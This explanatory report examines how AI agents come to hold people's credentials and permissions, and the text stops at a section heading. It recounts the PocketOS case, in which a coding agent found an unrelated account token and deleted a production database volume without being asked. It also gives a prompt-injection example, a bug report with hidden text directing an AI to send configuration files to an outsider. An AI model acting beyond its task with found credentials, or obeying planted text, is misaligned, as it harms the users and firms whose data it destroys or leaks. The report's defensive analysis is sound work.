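# AI agents that act with people's credentials, approval steps and outdated documentation

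## What do AI agents take over from the people they work for?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a command line, a browser or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). A person gives it a goal, such as finding out why a test server is down and fixing it. The agent runs a command, reads the output and picks the next command until it treats the job as finished or gets stuck. Companies often run agents in systems they built for employees. The agent then inherits an employee's login and access, the steps at which employees need a colleague's approval, and the documented procedures that employees wrote for one another. Usually nobody has redesigned these for agents.

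Ordinary software has run with people's permissions for decades. In a conventional program, a developer fixes the sequence of operations in the code, so a reviewer can read beforehand what the program will do with its permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent puts the sequence together while it runs. The paper describes an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records, which it can process locally or send to a hosted service. The user gets a report either way, but using the hosted service also discloses the records to another party. A user who states only the goal has not said whether that disclosure is acceptable.

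### Who is acting, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. O'Reilly's *Identity and Access Management* compares authentication to presenting an ID card. At an office door, a guard authenticates a visitor by checking the photo on their badge, but the visitor is authorized to enter only the rooms that the badge opens.

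A credential is anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, a key, a token or a logged-in session. A token is data that a system issues, often after a login, and that a program sends with each request instead of the password. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, because the system doesn't check whether the holder is the person they were issued to.

A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on in order to act. In a hospital, the ward nurse role might let whoever is on shift open the medicine cupboard, so the hospital doesn't need a separate list of permissions for every nurse. A service account is an account made for software, such as a backup program that copies files every night. These accounts are often long-lived and shared, which is convenient but makes it hard to tell afterwards who used them.

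These checks do not normally distinguish a person from an agent that holds her credentials. If an engineer starts an agent in a terminal where she has already logged in, the agent's commands go out under her identity and the authorization check gives the answer it would have given her. Permissions that an agent has because a person or account it runs under has them, and not because someone chose them for its task, are inherited access. (A company can instead give the agent a delegated token with limits of its own.)

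The hazard is much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* noted that a program written by somebody else can use every permission of the user who runs it, so the user needs some faith in whoever supplied it.

### Least privilege and separation of privilege

The same paper lists eight design principles for protecting information, two of which recur throughout the debate about agents. One of these, least privilege, is that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder wanted mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies to honest mistakes as much as to attacks. It also leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. People follow it at home when they give a house-sitter the front-door key but not the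 combination to the safe.

Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. If different people hold the two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Banks use this for safe-deposit boxes. Saltzer and Schroeder did not present their principles as absolute rules. They treated a violation as a symptom of possible trouble, which a designer should investigate and may find acceptable.

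Least privilege is hard to apply when nobody knows in advance what the job will need. Zhou and Zhang make this point about agents, whose plans are often incomplete when a user hands over authority. The agent may discover halfway through that it needs a file or a tool nobody had thought of. Engineers face the same difficulty when they repair systems. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter from Google on access control, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues invite engineers to consider how many of the commands they improvise during an outage could make it worse with a single typo. They also warn that strict limits take engineering time and leave people waiting for permission. A company that wants its engineers to fix unforeseen faults at night will be tempted to give them wide roles.

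### Approval steps and runbooks

An approval step requires a designated person to agree before an action takes effect, as when a manager signs an expense claim. Saltzer and Schroeder described a related idea, the "prescript", a rule that someone must satisfy before gaining access, so that people have a chance to use their judgement and intervene. They suggested, for example, delaying a change to permissions by a day, or holding it until a second person attempts the same change.

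The second suggestion is close to what people now call the two-person rule, which requires one person to make a change and a different person to approve it. Hospital staff apply the rule when one nurse prepares a dangerous drug and another checks the dose. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check on the code and configuration that the company deploys, meant to ensure that an employee acting alone cannot affect user data without proper authorization and justification. The check applies whatever the employee's motives, including when someone has stolen the account or the employee received access by mistake.

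An approval is only useful if the approver can refuse. Barrett and colleagues note that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at their desk. They also prefer approvals of small, well-defined operations. A colleague who approves one specific command knows fairly precisely what will happen, but letting someone act under a powerful role means agreeing to whatever that person does with it.

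A runbook, or playbook, is a written procedure for operating a system or dealing with a known fault. One example is a card beside an office boiler that shows which valve to close when the pressure drops. In a software company, the person who usually reads the runbook is the on-call engineer, who is available during a set period to respond when something breaks. According to Google's *On-Call*, a playbook entry explains how serious an alert is, suggests ways of finding the cause and lists possible actions. GitLab's *Alert Playbook Management* adds that having this information in one place saves the engineer time and can make an alert on an unfamiliar service much less stressful.

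Engineers who use runbooks also often complain about them. Rees (2020), in *Why I Hate Our Playbooks*, calls it infeasible to assume that any playbook is complete. The blogger josvisser argues in *The loneliness of the long distance runbook* that runbooks are always out of date unless nothing in the environment ever changes, and that they should not give the impression that people with no knowledge of the system can carry them out. These are practitioners' opinions, not measurements, but they fit the maintenance practice at Google, where the on-call engineer is supposed to update the playbook whenever the corresponding alert fires. That works if the reader can tell what is wrong with the text. A stale instruction (one that was correct until a later change made it wrong, but is still presented as current) stays in place until someone who knows it is wrong comes across it.

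### An engineer, an agent and a failing service

In an invented example, an online retailer's staging service fails one night. Staging is the copy of the order system where developers test changes, and production is the live system that customers use. The on-call engineer starts an AI agent in her terminal under her own role and asks it to repair staging.

Her role can also delete production resources, because whoever is on call sometimes has to remove broken production machines quickly. The company's two-person rule requires a colleague to approve every change that goes through the deployment pipeline, the automated route by which new code reaches production. A delete command issued directly under her role bypasses the pipeline, so nobody has to approve it.

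The runbook's instructions for this fault are to delete the environment "orders-test" and rebuild it from the stored configuration. Some months ago a colleague renamed the environments but didn't update the runbook. Staging is now "orders-b", production is "orders-a", and nothing called "orders-test" exists.

If the engineer did the repair by hand, she would type the old name, get an error, remember the renaming and delete "orders-b". If she had forgotten which environment was which, she would probably check before deleting anything. The agent gets the same error. It can list the environments and see two candidates, but the runbook gives it no way to choose between them. If it chooses "orders-a", her role permits the deletion, and the deletion doesn't trigger the pipeline's approval step. The company is invented, but two incidents at Amazon are relevant to parts of the example. One was an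 outage involving its coding agent Kiro, and the other involved an outdated internal wiki.

### The person between the permission and the act

The company's arrangements were tolerable because of an assumption nobody had to write down, that a person with judgement, some hesitation and local knowledge would decide whether to use a permission. Her role could allow more than her daily work required because she would not delete production casually. For the same reason, the two-person rule could cover one route and leave another open. The runbook could go out of date because its readers had heard about the renaming.

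Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that organisations give trusted insiders a lot of authority but surround it with supervision, professional duty and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation. An employee who is able and formally permitted to do something may still hold back because it is inappropriate in the circumstances. A company can turn some of these controls into technical ones, for example by implementing separation of duties as an independent approval, or a written procedure as a rule that software enforces. Other controls have no straightforward technical equivalent, since an agent has no career to protect and does not face penalties as a person does. Shajari adds that a company cannot assume an agent will recognise an exceptional situation and limit itself.

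This comparison should not idealize the employee. Barrett and colleagues start from the premise that companies cannot rely on people to be perfect, because people mistype commands and fall for phishing emails. A story in ACM Queue describes an on-call engineer who faces falling traffic and a script she does not know. She hesitates, then calls her technical lead and reaches voicemail. She finds a document with one-line descriptions of the script's options and runs the restart option, hoping it will work, but the traffic drops further. In a sense, all the human checks were there, since she doubted, tried to ask someone and looked for documentation, but she still ran the command.

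She did have doubts, though, so she telephoned first. Agents may have fewer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. The paper argues that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current AI systems, and that a model complies with any request that does not trigger a hard violation. A request to rebuild a staging environment would not trigger one. The paper recommends that developers build in some friction, so that an agent questions a request or asks for human verification when the context is ambiguous. Like Shajari's, this argument is based on how organisations and models work, and it does not establish how often an agent would delete the wrong environment.

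An agent also lacks local knowledge, as any newcomer does. Companies deal with this by making newcomers wait. Most reliability teams at Google expect a new hire to need three to nine months to get ready for on-call work. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes training in which new engineers study past failures and get some hands-on experience before they shadow a colleague's shifts and start fixing outdated documentation. The agent in the example, however, had the on-call engineer's full permissions from its first command.

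An agent can do some of the missing checks itself, a few of them with less effort than a tired person at three in the morning. It could look up which of the two environments receives customer traffic before it deletes either. It could search old messages and change records for the renaming, provided someone wrote it down where the agent can read it. It could also show the engineer exactly what the command would remove and wait for a reply before running it.

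None of these checks would expand what the agent is allowed to do. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a trusted directory, which can provide evidence of who a report's authorized recipient is but cannot approve sending that person anything more. Similarly, the agent can confirm from a traffic reading that "orders-b" is staging, but neither that reading nor a line in a runbook gives it permission to delete production. The engineer asked only for a repair to staging. Her role does not enforce that limit, so a command to delete "orders-a" will succeed whether or not the agent has checked anything first.

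## How does an agent come to hold a person's credentials?

The engineer in the example gave her agent the power to delete production by starting it in a terminal where she had already logged in. Other users grant access more deliberately, for instance by clicking through a consent screen to connect an agent to their calendar or by pasting a password into the chat.

These routes differ in how deliberately anyone gave the agent access. In access by design, a person chooses to grant it. In access by default, the agent gets the access that comes with the place where it runs, unless somebody removes it. In access by discovery, the agent finds a credential while working on something else. The routes also differ in what the agent receives, whose name the target system records and when the access ends.

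### Access by default

A command-line agent usually runs as a program under the user's account on her computer, so the operating system lets it read the files she can read. On an engineer's laptop, those files tend to include many credentials. Cloud tools keep profiles, which are saved logins or keys for cloud accounts, in her home directory. The tool that controls a cluster (a group of servers that run software jointly) reads a configuration file that contains the cluster's address and a way to log in. Programs in a terminal session can also read environment variables, which are named values such as a database address or an access key.

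An agent can get a person's credentials through environment variables, which a new process on Unix systems inherits from the process that started it. *Using Bedrock with Claude Code*, a blog post by the security company Imperva, explains what this means for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some companies reach the underlying model through Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), so a developer may put her AWS keys in environment variables to let Claude Code call it. Although she supplied the keys only for that purpose, every command the agent runs inherits them too. AWS then treats any AWS command the agent runs as the developer's own, with all her account's permissions.

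SSH is the usual protocol for logging in to a remote server. An SSH agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, is a small background program that holds the user's unlocked keys and uses them to answer login challenges. If an AI agent's commands can reach this program, the AI agent can log in to the server without reading a key, so hiding the key files is not enough to prevent this.

In all these cases, the target system records the engineer, or whoever else owns the stored credential, as the one who acted. The agent's access lasts as long as the credential is valid. Some cloud logins expire within hours, while a key saved in a file may work for years. The key remains in the file after the agent is closed, so the next session can use it.

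Users can narrow the default. Anthropic offers a sandbox for Claude Code that is off until the user turns it on. The operating system then limits where the agent's shell commands can write and which network domains they can reach, and a further setting blocks the credential files and environment variables that the user lists. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so local MCP servers, which are programs that supply the agent with extra tools, still run with the user's full access. According to an older version of Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands could by default read the whole computer except certain denied directories, so turning on the sandbox did not necessarily hide a key file.

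*Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes comparable settings for Codex, OpenAI's command-line agent. A filter can remove environment variables such as access tokens before a command runs. An administrator can also block the agent from reading SSH keys and cloud credentials on every developer's machine, though these file rules protect only the locations they list.

Anthropic also runs Claude Code in cloud environments that shut down automatically after the session. Its Remote Control feature looks similar because the user works through a web page, but the page connects to a process on her own machine. The connection uses short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, but code still runs locally, where her files are.

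A browser agent gets its access from the user's logged-in sessions. When a user logs in to a website, the site gives her browser a session cookie, which keeps her logged in from page to page. An agent that operates her browser can act on any site where she is signed in. It doesn't need her password or a second login step, such as a code on her phone, because she has already completed the login. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, South (2025) notes that such agents bypass the controls that services put on their APIs. The site receives clicks and form entries from a valid session, and South considers it nearly impossible to tell the agent's from the user's. The access ends when she logs out or the site ends the session. If she gives the agent a separate browser profile, the agent has only the sessions she opens there.

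### Access by design

OAuth is a standard that lets a person connect an application to a service without giving the application her password. The application sends her to the service's login page. After she logs in, a consent screen lists the permissions the application requests, such as reading her calendar. If she agrees, the service issues the application a token for those permissions.

So an agent connected by OAuth can have less access than its user, which neither default route offers. How much less depends on which permissions the application requests and whether anyone reads the consent screen. Knowing which application has the token doesn't always show who is responsible for it. South describes a registration method that the MCP community adopted so that any client could connect easily, and criticises it for creating clients with no link to an accountable developer or organisation.

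The target system's records also depend on how the service uses the token. Under delegation, the token identifies both the user and the agent acting for her, whereas under impersonation the agent acts under the user's identity and the system can identify only her. According to South, services often log an agent's API calls in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own. An OAuth access token normally expires, but a task may outlast it, so applications can often obtain new tokens without asking the user again. In that case, access continues until she or an administrator withdraws the grant.

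An administrator can also deliberately give an agent the key to a shared service account. The agent then gets every permission the account has accumulated for its various users. The target system records only the account, not which agent made a request or who asked for it. A commentary in SC Media describes the typical shared service account as having administrator permissions and a token that somebody replaces when they remember to.

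A service account can also give the agent more access than the person instructing it. Wing Security, a vendor, points out in an article for The Hacker News that an employee who isn't allowed to open certain data can request it from an agent that has access. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. An agent using the employee's own login would at least be denied the same data.

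The crudest way to give an agent access is to paste a secret into the prompt. Suppose the engineer's agent can't log in to a database, so she copies the password into the conversation. She means it for one query, but the agent now has the password and every permission attached to it. The database records the agent's actions under the account the password belongs to. Deleting the conversation doesn't disable the password, and copies may remain in the session history or in the logs of any system that handled the prompt. The only reliable way to end the access is to change the password.

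### Access by discovery

To find the cause of a fault, an agent often reads configuration files, logs and the company wiki, and some of these contain working credentials. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports where 1,000 IT, security and software staff said they keep secrets such as API keys. Respondents could choose several answers. Sixty per cent used a dedicated vault, but 30% used environment files, 26% kept secrets as plain text in a remote code repository, 23% sent them to teammates by chat or email, and 19% put them in a shared document, spreadsheet or wiki. According to the SC Media commentary, 29 million secrets were exposed in public commits on GitHub in 2025.

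These habits are older than agents. A colleague who found a key in a wiki might also have used it, though she would probably have wondered whose it was. An agent in the middle of a task may treat the key only as a way to make the next command work, even though finding a key is not permission to use it. The target system records the key's owner as the user, and that owner may be a colleague or a service with no connection to the task. The access lasts until somebody replaces the key, which may not happen because nobody knows that the agent found it.

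| Route | How it arises | What the agent receives | Identity the target system records | When the access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line agent running as the user | Default | The user's files, environment variables, cloud profiles, SSH logins and cluster configuration | The user, or the owner of the stored credential | When each credential expires or someone revokes it |
| Browser agent in a logged-in session | Default | Every session open in that browser | The user | When the user logs out or the site ends the session |
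| OAuth grant to a connected application | Design | A token for the permissions on the consent screen | The user, and the application if the service logs it | When the token expires without renewal and when someone withdraws the grant |
| Shared service account | Design | All the account's permissions | The service account | When someone replaces the key or disables the account |
| Secret pasted into a prompt | Design | The secret and every permission attached to it | The secret's owner | When the secret expires or someone replaces it |
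| Secret found in a file, log or wiki | Discovery | The secret and every permission attached to it | The secret's owner, who may have no part in the task | When the secret expires or someone replaces it |

### Why companies use these routes

Survey results in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) give some idea of how common these arrangements are. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions*, 228 IT and security professionals answered the online survey in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. When asked how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts, 52% of respondents named an application or workload identity, 43% a shared service account, 36% a dedicated agent identity and 31% a human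 user's identity. The answers overlap because many companies use several of these arrangements.

Agents come to hold people's credentials partly because many older applications have no way to represent an agent acting on someone's behalf. They have a table of users and perhaps a few service accounts. A company that wants an agent to work in such an application soon will use whatever credentials the application accepts. South suggests putting a gateway in front of the application to check the agent's own identity and then pass on the key the application expects, but someone has to build and run that gateway.

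Narrow permissions also take work. As Zhou and Zhang argued, nobody may know beforehand what an agent's task will require, so an administrator who starts with very few permissions has to keep adding more as commands fail. Baron asked how long it takes to set up and maintain authentication for a typical agent. Twenty-three per cent of respondents said one to three days, 20% said four to ten and 7% said more than ten, while 32% didn't know. A few days is reasonable for one important agent, but it is a long time for a developer who wants to try something out this afternoon and whose own login would work immediately.

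A new identity also needs an owner to approve it, review what it can do and remove it when the agent is retired. Respondents to Baron's survey placed the main responsibility for agents' access with security (28%), development or engineering (21%) or IT (19%), and 9% said it had no clear owner. In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT pros feel ill-equipped to prevent attacks via NHI* (2026), 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities. An employee's account already has a manager responsible for it and, usually, a process for closing it when she leaves, so if the agent uses her account, nobody has to decide who would own a new one.

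Borrowing a user's login can also protect company data, because an agent limited to her permissions can't show her anything the company keeps from her. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that IT leaders told Delinea, another security company, that they use a user's existing permissions to limit her agent. This prevents the problem that Wing Security describes with shared agents, but it still gives the agent all of the employee's access when the task may need only a tiny part of it.

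### How access grows and outlasts the task

Employees often accumulate permissions before they start using an agent. They get access to a project's systems and keep it after they move on, because nobody sees removing it as urgent. Help Net Security notes that an agent can inherit privileges its user accumulated over years, even if they are unrelated to its task. Shared agents accumulate permissions too. Wing Security describes teams adding integrations as they find new uses for an agent, while old permissions remain after roles change and people leave.

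Stopping an agent's access can then take several steps. If the engineer closes her terminal, the program stops but the credential still works. If she revokes the credential, a session the agent opened earlier may continue, and Help Net Security reports that some organisations need additional time to end it. The agent may also have passed part of its authority to another agent, and South observes that some kinds of token provide no immediate way to extend a revocation down such a chain. The agent's registration and other systems' trust in it may survive even a successful revocation, so South treats removing the identity altogether as a separate step.

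An agent can also keep its access after the employee who used it leaves. Closing her account would not cancel a service account's key that she had given the agent. Wing Security presents personal agents as the easy case because they lose access when their users do, which is true if closing the user's account also cancels the tokens and sessions that came from it. In October 2026, Delinea (2026) published a survey of 1,000 senior finance and finance-technology leaders in the US and UK, 879 of whom used AI tools or agents in critical business applications. The company says a "sizable share" reported agents that kept operating after the person who deployed them had left, but its announcement gives no percentage.

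Cutting off access promptly can also disrupt work. A network administrator told 1Password that a major outage happened because an agent was using an expired credential and nobody knew. In the same survey, 38% of respondents reported disruptions or delays caused by expiry and other credential problems in accounts and keys made for software. A developer who has been through this may well prefer a key that never expires. Delinea (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 IT decision-makers in March, and 59% said their organisations lacked a viable alternative to permanent privileged access for software identities, including agents.

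### What the 1Password and Delinea surveys found

1Password's survey, which ran from 26 May to 3 June 2026, covered 1,000 people working full-time in the United States at firms with at least 250 employees. Half worked in IT or security and half in development or engineering. Forty per cent of the developers said they give agents persistent access, which Atwell defines as access that nobody revokes when the task is complete. Seventy-one per cent of all respondents said agents could reach sensitive data, such as customer information or personnel records. At 41% of organisations, agents were reaching data that nobody had approved for them.

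The survey also asked who "is ultimately held accountable" for agents' behaviour in practice. Twenty-four per cent named team or department leaders, 19% the person using the agent, 17% the company's leadership and 13% the security team. Five per cent said that the agent itself was accountable. When 1Password asked who should be held accountable, 65% chose someone other than the party they had just named. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, Jason Meller, a vice-president at 1Password, proposes holding whoever authorised the agent's access accountable, regardless of who typed the prompts. This works well when someone deliberately gave the agent its access. It is harder to apply to the engineer in the example, because her manager gave her the role for night-time emergencies and she never made a separate decision to give it to her agent.

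Delinea (2026) surveyed IT and security leaders and other employees, and released the results on 29 September. According to the headline, 87% of organisations saw an AI tool access sensitive data beyond its scope in the past year. Nearly all the leaders (99.7%) said their organisation had a formal policy on what data AI tools could access, but 42% had no automatic way to remove the access when a session ended. Only 36% could always trace an agent's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. Among the employees, 76% said they had bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems.

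The 41% and 87% figures differ partly because the companies asked different questions. 1Password asked about data that agents had no approval to reach, while Delinea asked about access beyond what the task required. An agent that reads a whole customer table to answer a query about one customer would count under Delinea's question, even if the company had approved access to the table. Help Net Security writes that the leaders "reported or suspected" such access, so Delinea's figure may include respondents with no confirmed case.

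Both companies sell products for the problem they measured. 1Password markets Unified Access, which ITPro's *AI agents are creating new identity security risks* describes as a way to deploy agents while keeping control of their credentials. Delinea sells a platform that controls what people and agents can do and for how long. The companies also chose the questions and the headlines, though their commercial interest doesn't make the answers false. According to Atwell, 33% of developers who use agents reported a breach or security incident from identities with too many permissions. The question covered all non-human identities, including ordinary service accounts and API keys, so the figure doesn't show that an agent was involved in any of these incidents.

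Survey respondents can describe their own habits, such as leaving an agent's access in place, fairly reliably. They are less able to say what agents across the company have opened, and 71% of 1Password's respondents admitted to gaps in their view of which agents use credentials. They might report a vague suspicion, but they would not report an agent that read the wrong files without their noticing. Neither survey shows how many agents' actions went beyond their task, or by which route those agents got access. Companies could look for this in their own logs, but where an agent used a person's login, the log may contain only the person's name.

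## What goes wrong when an agent has a person's full access?

An agent with a person's full access can do damage while every system around it works as its designers intended. Four kinds of failure are worth separating, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another:

- The agent carries out a destructive act that its permissions allow but its task did not call for.
- The agent uses a credential that someone created for another purpose.
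- The agent becomes a confused deputy, using its authority on behalf of an outsider who has none.
- A shared agent gives a junior employee data that only the agent's own account may see.

### Acts and credentials outside the task

In the retailer's example, the cloud provider checks whether the engineer's role may delete "orders-a", but not whether repairing staging requires deleting it. The check is the same when she types the command herself, but then she at least knows what she is trying to do.

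Someone who creates an access key usually has one job in mind, but the key works for every operation its permissions cover. Unless they limit the permissions to that job, the key's purpose exists only in their memory, or perhaps in a comment beside the key. An agent that finds the key can try it to see what it gives access to, but this won't show the agent what the owner intended it for.

Either failure can happen without the other. An agent can delete the wrong thing with the login its user gave it, or use a colleague's key for something harmless that the user requested. Both failures happened together at a company called PocketOS.

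### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The founder, Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day, before he knew whether he would get the data back.

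According to Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, and it was doing a routine task in staging. It ran into a "credential mismatch", which he doesn't explain, but the phrase usually means that the login details one system presents are not the ones another expects. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a virtual disk that holds a service's data. If Crane has the order right, it made that decision before it had the API token it needed, then looked for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

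Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service. He says Railway never warned him that the token could also delete volumes, and that he would not have stored it if he had known. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab acknowledges that the token covered the whole account, the widest access Railway offers, and that the creation process didn't make it obvious which type to pick. Crane calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning unrestricted, but Abdelwahab lists narrower types for a single workspace or project.

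The agent then sent a single request containing the token and the volume's ID. Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. Crane says it took nine seconds. Abdelwahab explains that the API had always run whatever an authenticated caller requested, and that an automated deployment script would have got the same result.

People who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the web page for managing services, had 48 hours to undo it. Railway had promoted this grace period in an earlier post, Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. The grace period did not cover deletions made through the API, and another customer had apparently found this out less than two weeks before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asks for any copy of a database from before the evening of 13 April.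 A Railway employee replies that API deletions are immediate and permanent, as the API documentation states.

PocketOS also lost access to the volume's backups. Crane says Railway stored them in the volume itself, and Railway had warned in a list of caveats that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The most recent copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

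Recovery was possible because Railway keeps what Abdelwahab calls "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Those 30 minutes can't have started with Crane's first public message, since his Saturday post already quotes a reply from Cooper. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the data as restored "apparently in full". The permanent loss described in the first news reports therefore did not happen, but PocketOS and its customers still had a weekend of emergency work.

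Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and began to delay deleting the backups. It announced the first change on 1 May in *Changelog #0288* (2026), commenting that one command shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database. Abdelwahab also promised to look again at how customers choose a token's scope.

Crane and Railway both had reasons to emphasise the other's mistakes. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Railway was promoting its platform to people who work through agents. Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. Crane mostly blamed Railway and Cursor, though PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes him saying, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." Crane and Railway agree about the stored token, its broad permissions and the immediate deletion, so those points are fairly reliable. The details about the staging task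 and the credential mismatch come only from Crane. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### The agent's own explanation

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer as a confession. The agent said it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". It said it had not checked whether several environments shared the volume, had not read Railway's documentation and had violated every principle it was given.

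The agent's answer is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model produces such an answer as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation plausibly, and it has no stored list of its reasons to consult. The conversation already included the deletion and a question from the person it had harmed, so an apology for guessing would be a likely reply whatever the cause.

Parts of the answer can be checked against the session log, which would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation and whether anyone had asked it to delete something. Crane's post reproduces the command and the explanation, but not the log. It is harder to verify whether the agent believed the volume belonged to staging. A note the agent wrote before it sent the command would be better evidence of this than a statement made afterwards.

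The explanation also makes the rules look clearer than they may have been. The rule the agent quotes prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a volume is not a git command. The agent later argued, reasonably, that the deletion was far worse than anything mentioned in the rule, but this doesn't show that it applied the rule to the deletion beforehand. Crane says the project also had its own safety rules.

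### Which single change would have prevented the loss?

PocketOS faced a service interruption and the possible permanent loss of three months of data. Some of the proposed remedies would have prevented only one of these harms.

Whether a narrower token would have prevented the deletion depends on how Railway narrows it. The types Abdelwahab describes limit a token to a workspace, a project or an environment within a project. Crane needed the token to manage domains, and if these were the addresses his customers used, the token had to work in production. In that case, a token limited to the production environment could probably still have deleted the production volume. The request would have failed with a token that could only change domains, but Abdelwahab's three ordinary token types don't include one. He does mention more granular permissions for outside applications that connect through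 OAuth. Railway's *Public API* documentation recommends account tokens for personal scripts and local development, which is roughly how Crane was using his.

Keeping the domain token out of the file would very likely have prevented the deletion, and PocketOS could have done this without Railway's help. It would have failed only if the agent had found another way in, such as a saved Railway login on the same computer. PocketOS would still have needed to store the token somewhere, preferably in a vault that releases it only for domain work.

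Separate backups would have limited the data loss to whatever had changed since the last copy, provided the agent's token couldn't delete them too, but they would not have prevented the deletion or the interruption. Railway's disaster backups were separate and did save the data. But Crane didn't know whether he could count on them and couldn't restore them himself, so they didn't help the rental firms on Saturday morning. Railway now tells customers that volume backups don't protect against deleting the volume, and recommends exporting the database separately.

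Delayed deletion would have protected the data, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes and would have had two days to undo the deletion. The service might still have gone offline until he did. A delay also covers only the operations to which the provider applies it. A customer who accidentally replaced a database volume in May learned from a reply on Railway's forum that the 48-hour delay applies to deleting a volume but not to wiping it (muckenhammer-create, *Production Data Loss*). An agent that logs in to the database and empties the tables would also bypass the delay.

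If the agent had stopped at the credential mismatch and asked for help, it would have prevented both harms. PocketOS had tried to get this behaviour with written rules and, as Crane points out, by paying for what he considered the best model on the market. He concluded that written rules are only advice to the model, so the API and the token system have to enforce them.

Delayed deletion is therefore the single measure most likely to have prevented the data loss. It would have worked regardless of what the agent did with that request, what the token allowed or where PocketOS had stored it. Preventing the deletion itself would have required limiting the token to domain operations or, more simply, keeping it out of the file.

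Abdelwahab recommends instead that agents connect through Railway's own MCP server, where the user chooses which projects an agent can reach and tokens expire quickly. The server offers only predefined tools, but their safety depends on what each one can do, and deleting a volume was a predefined operation of the API too. His claim that predefined tools make it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

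### The confused deputy

The PocketOS case involved no attacker, but outsiders can also cause damage by misdirecting a program that has more authority than they do. The standard example comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output.

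The directory contained the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of that file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write his debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy found it hard to say what was at fault. The compiler was right to let customers choose an output file, and a special check for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler the extra permission.

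Hardy thought the fundamental problem was that the compiler acted partly for the customer and partly for Tymshare, and couldn't tell the operating system which authority it meant to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. He preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A customer who has no capability for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler, so the trick fails.

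An AI agent can become a confused deputy through the text it reads. Suppose the retailer's engineer asks her agent to summarise bug reports from customers. One customer has hidden an instruction in a report, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to send the engineer's configuration files to an outside address. This is called prompt injection. The customer can't open those files, but the agent can. The model receives both the engineer's request and the bug report as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions are authorised.

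An attacker can do more through the agent than through the compiler. The Tymshare customer needed an account and could only choose a file name, whereas someone who files a bug report may need no account and can ask for anything the agent's tools can do. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that someone tricks into emailing sensitive documents to outsiders.

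Hardy's remedy helps when the task is narrow. If the agent can open the bug reports and do nothing else, a hidden instruction to send files will fail. But an agent that uses confidential records to answer customers' emails needs permission to read the records and send messages, and hidden text can exploit both permissions. Narrow access limits what an attacker can obtain, but the agent may still follow the wrong person's instructions.

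### A shared agent and a junior employee

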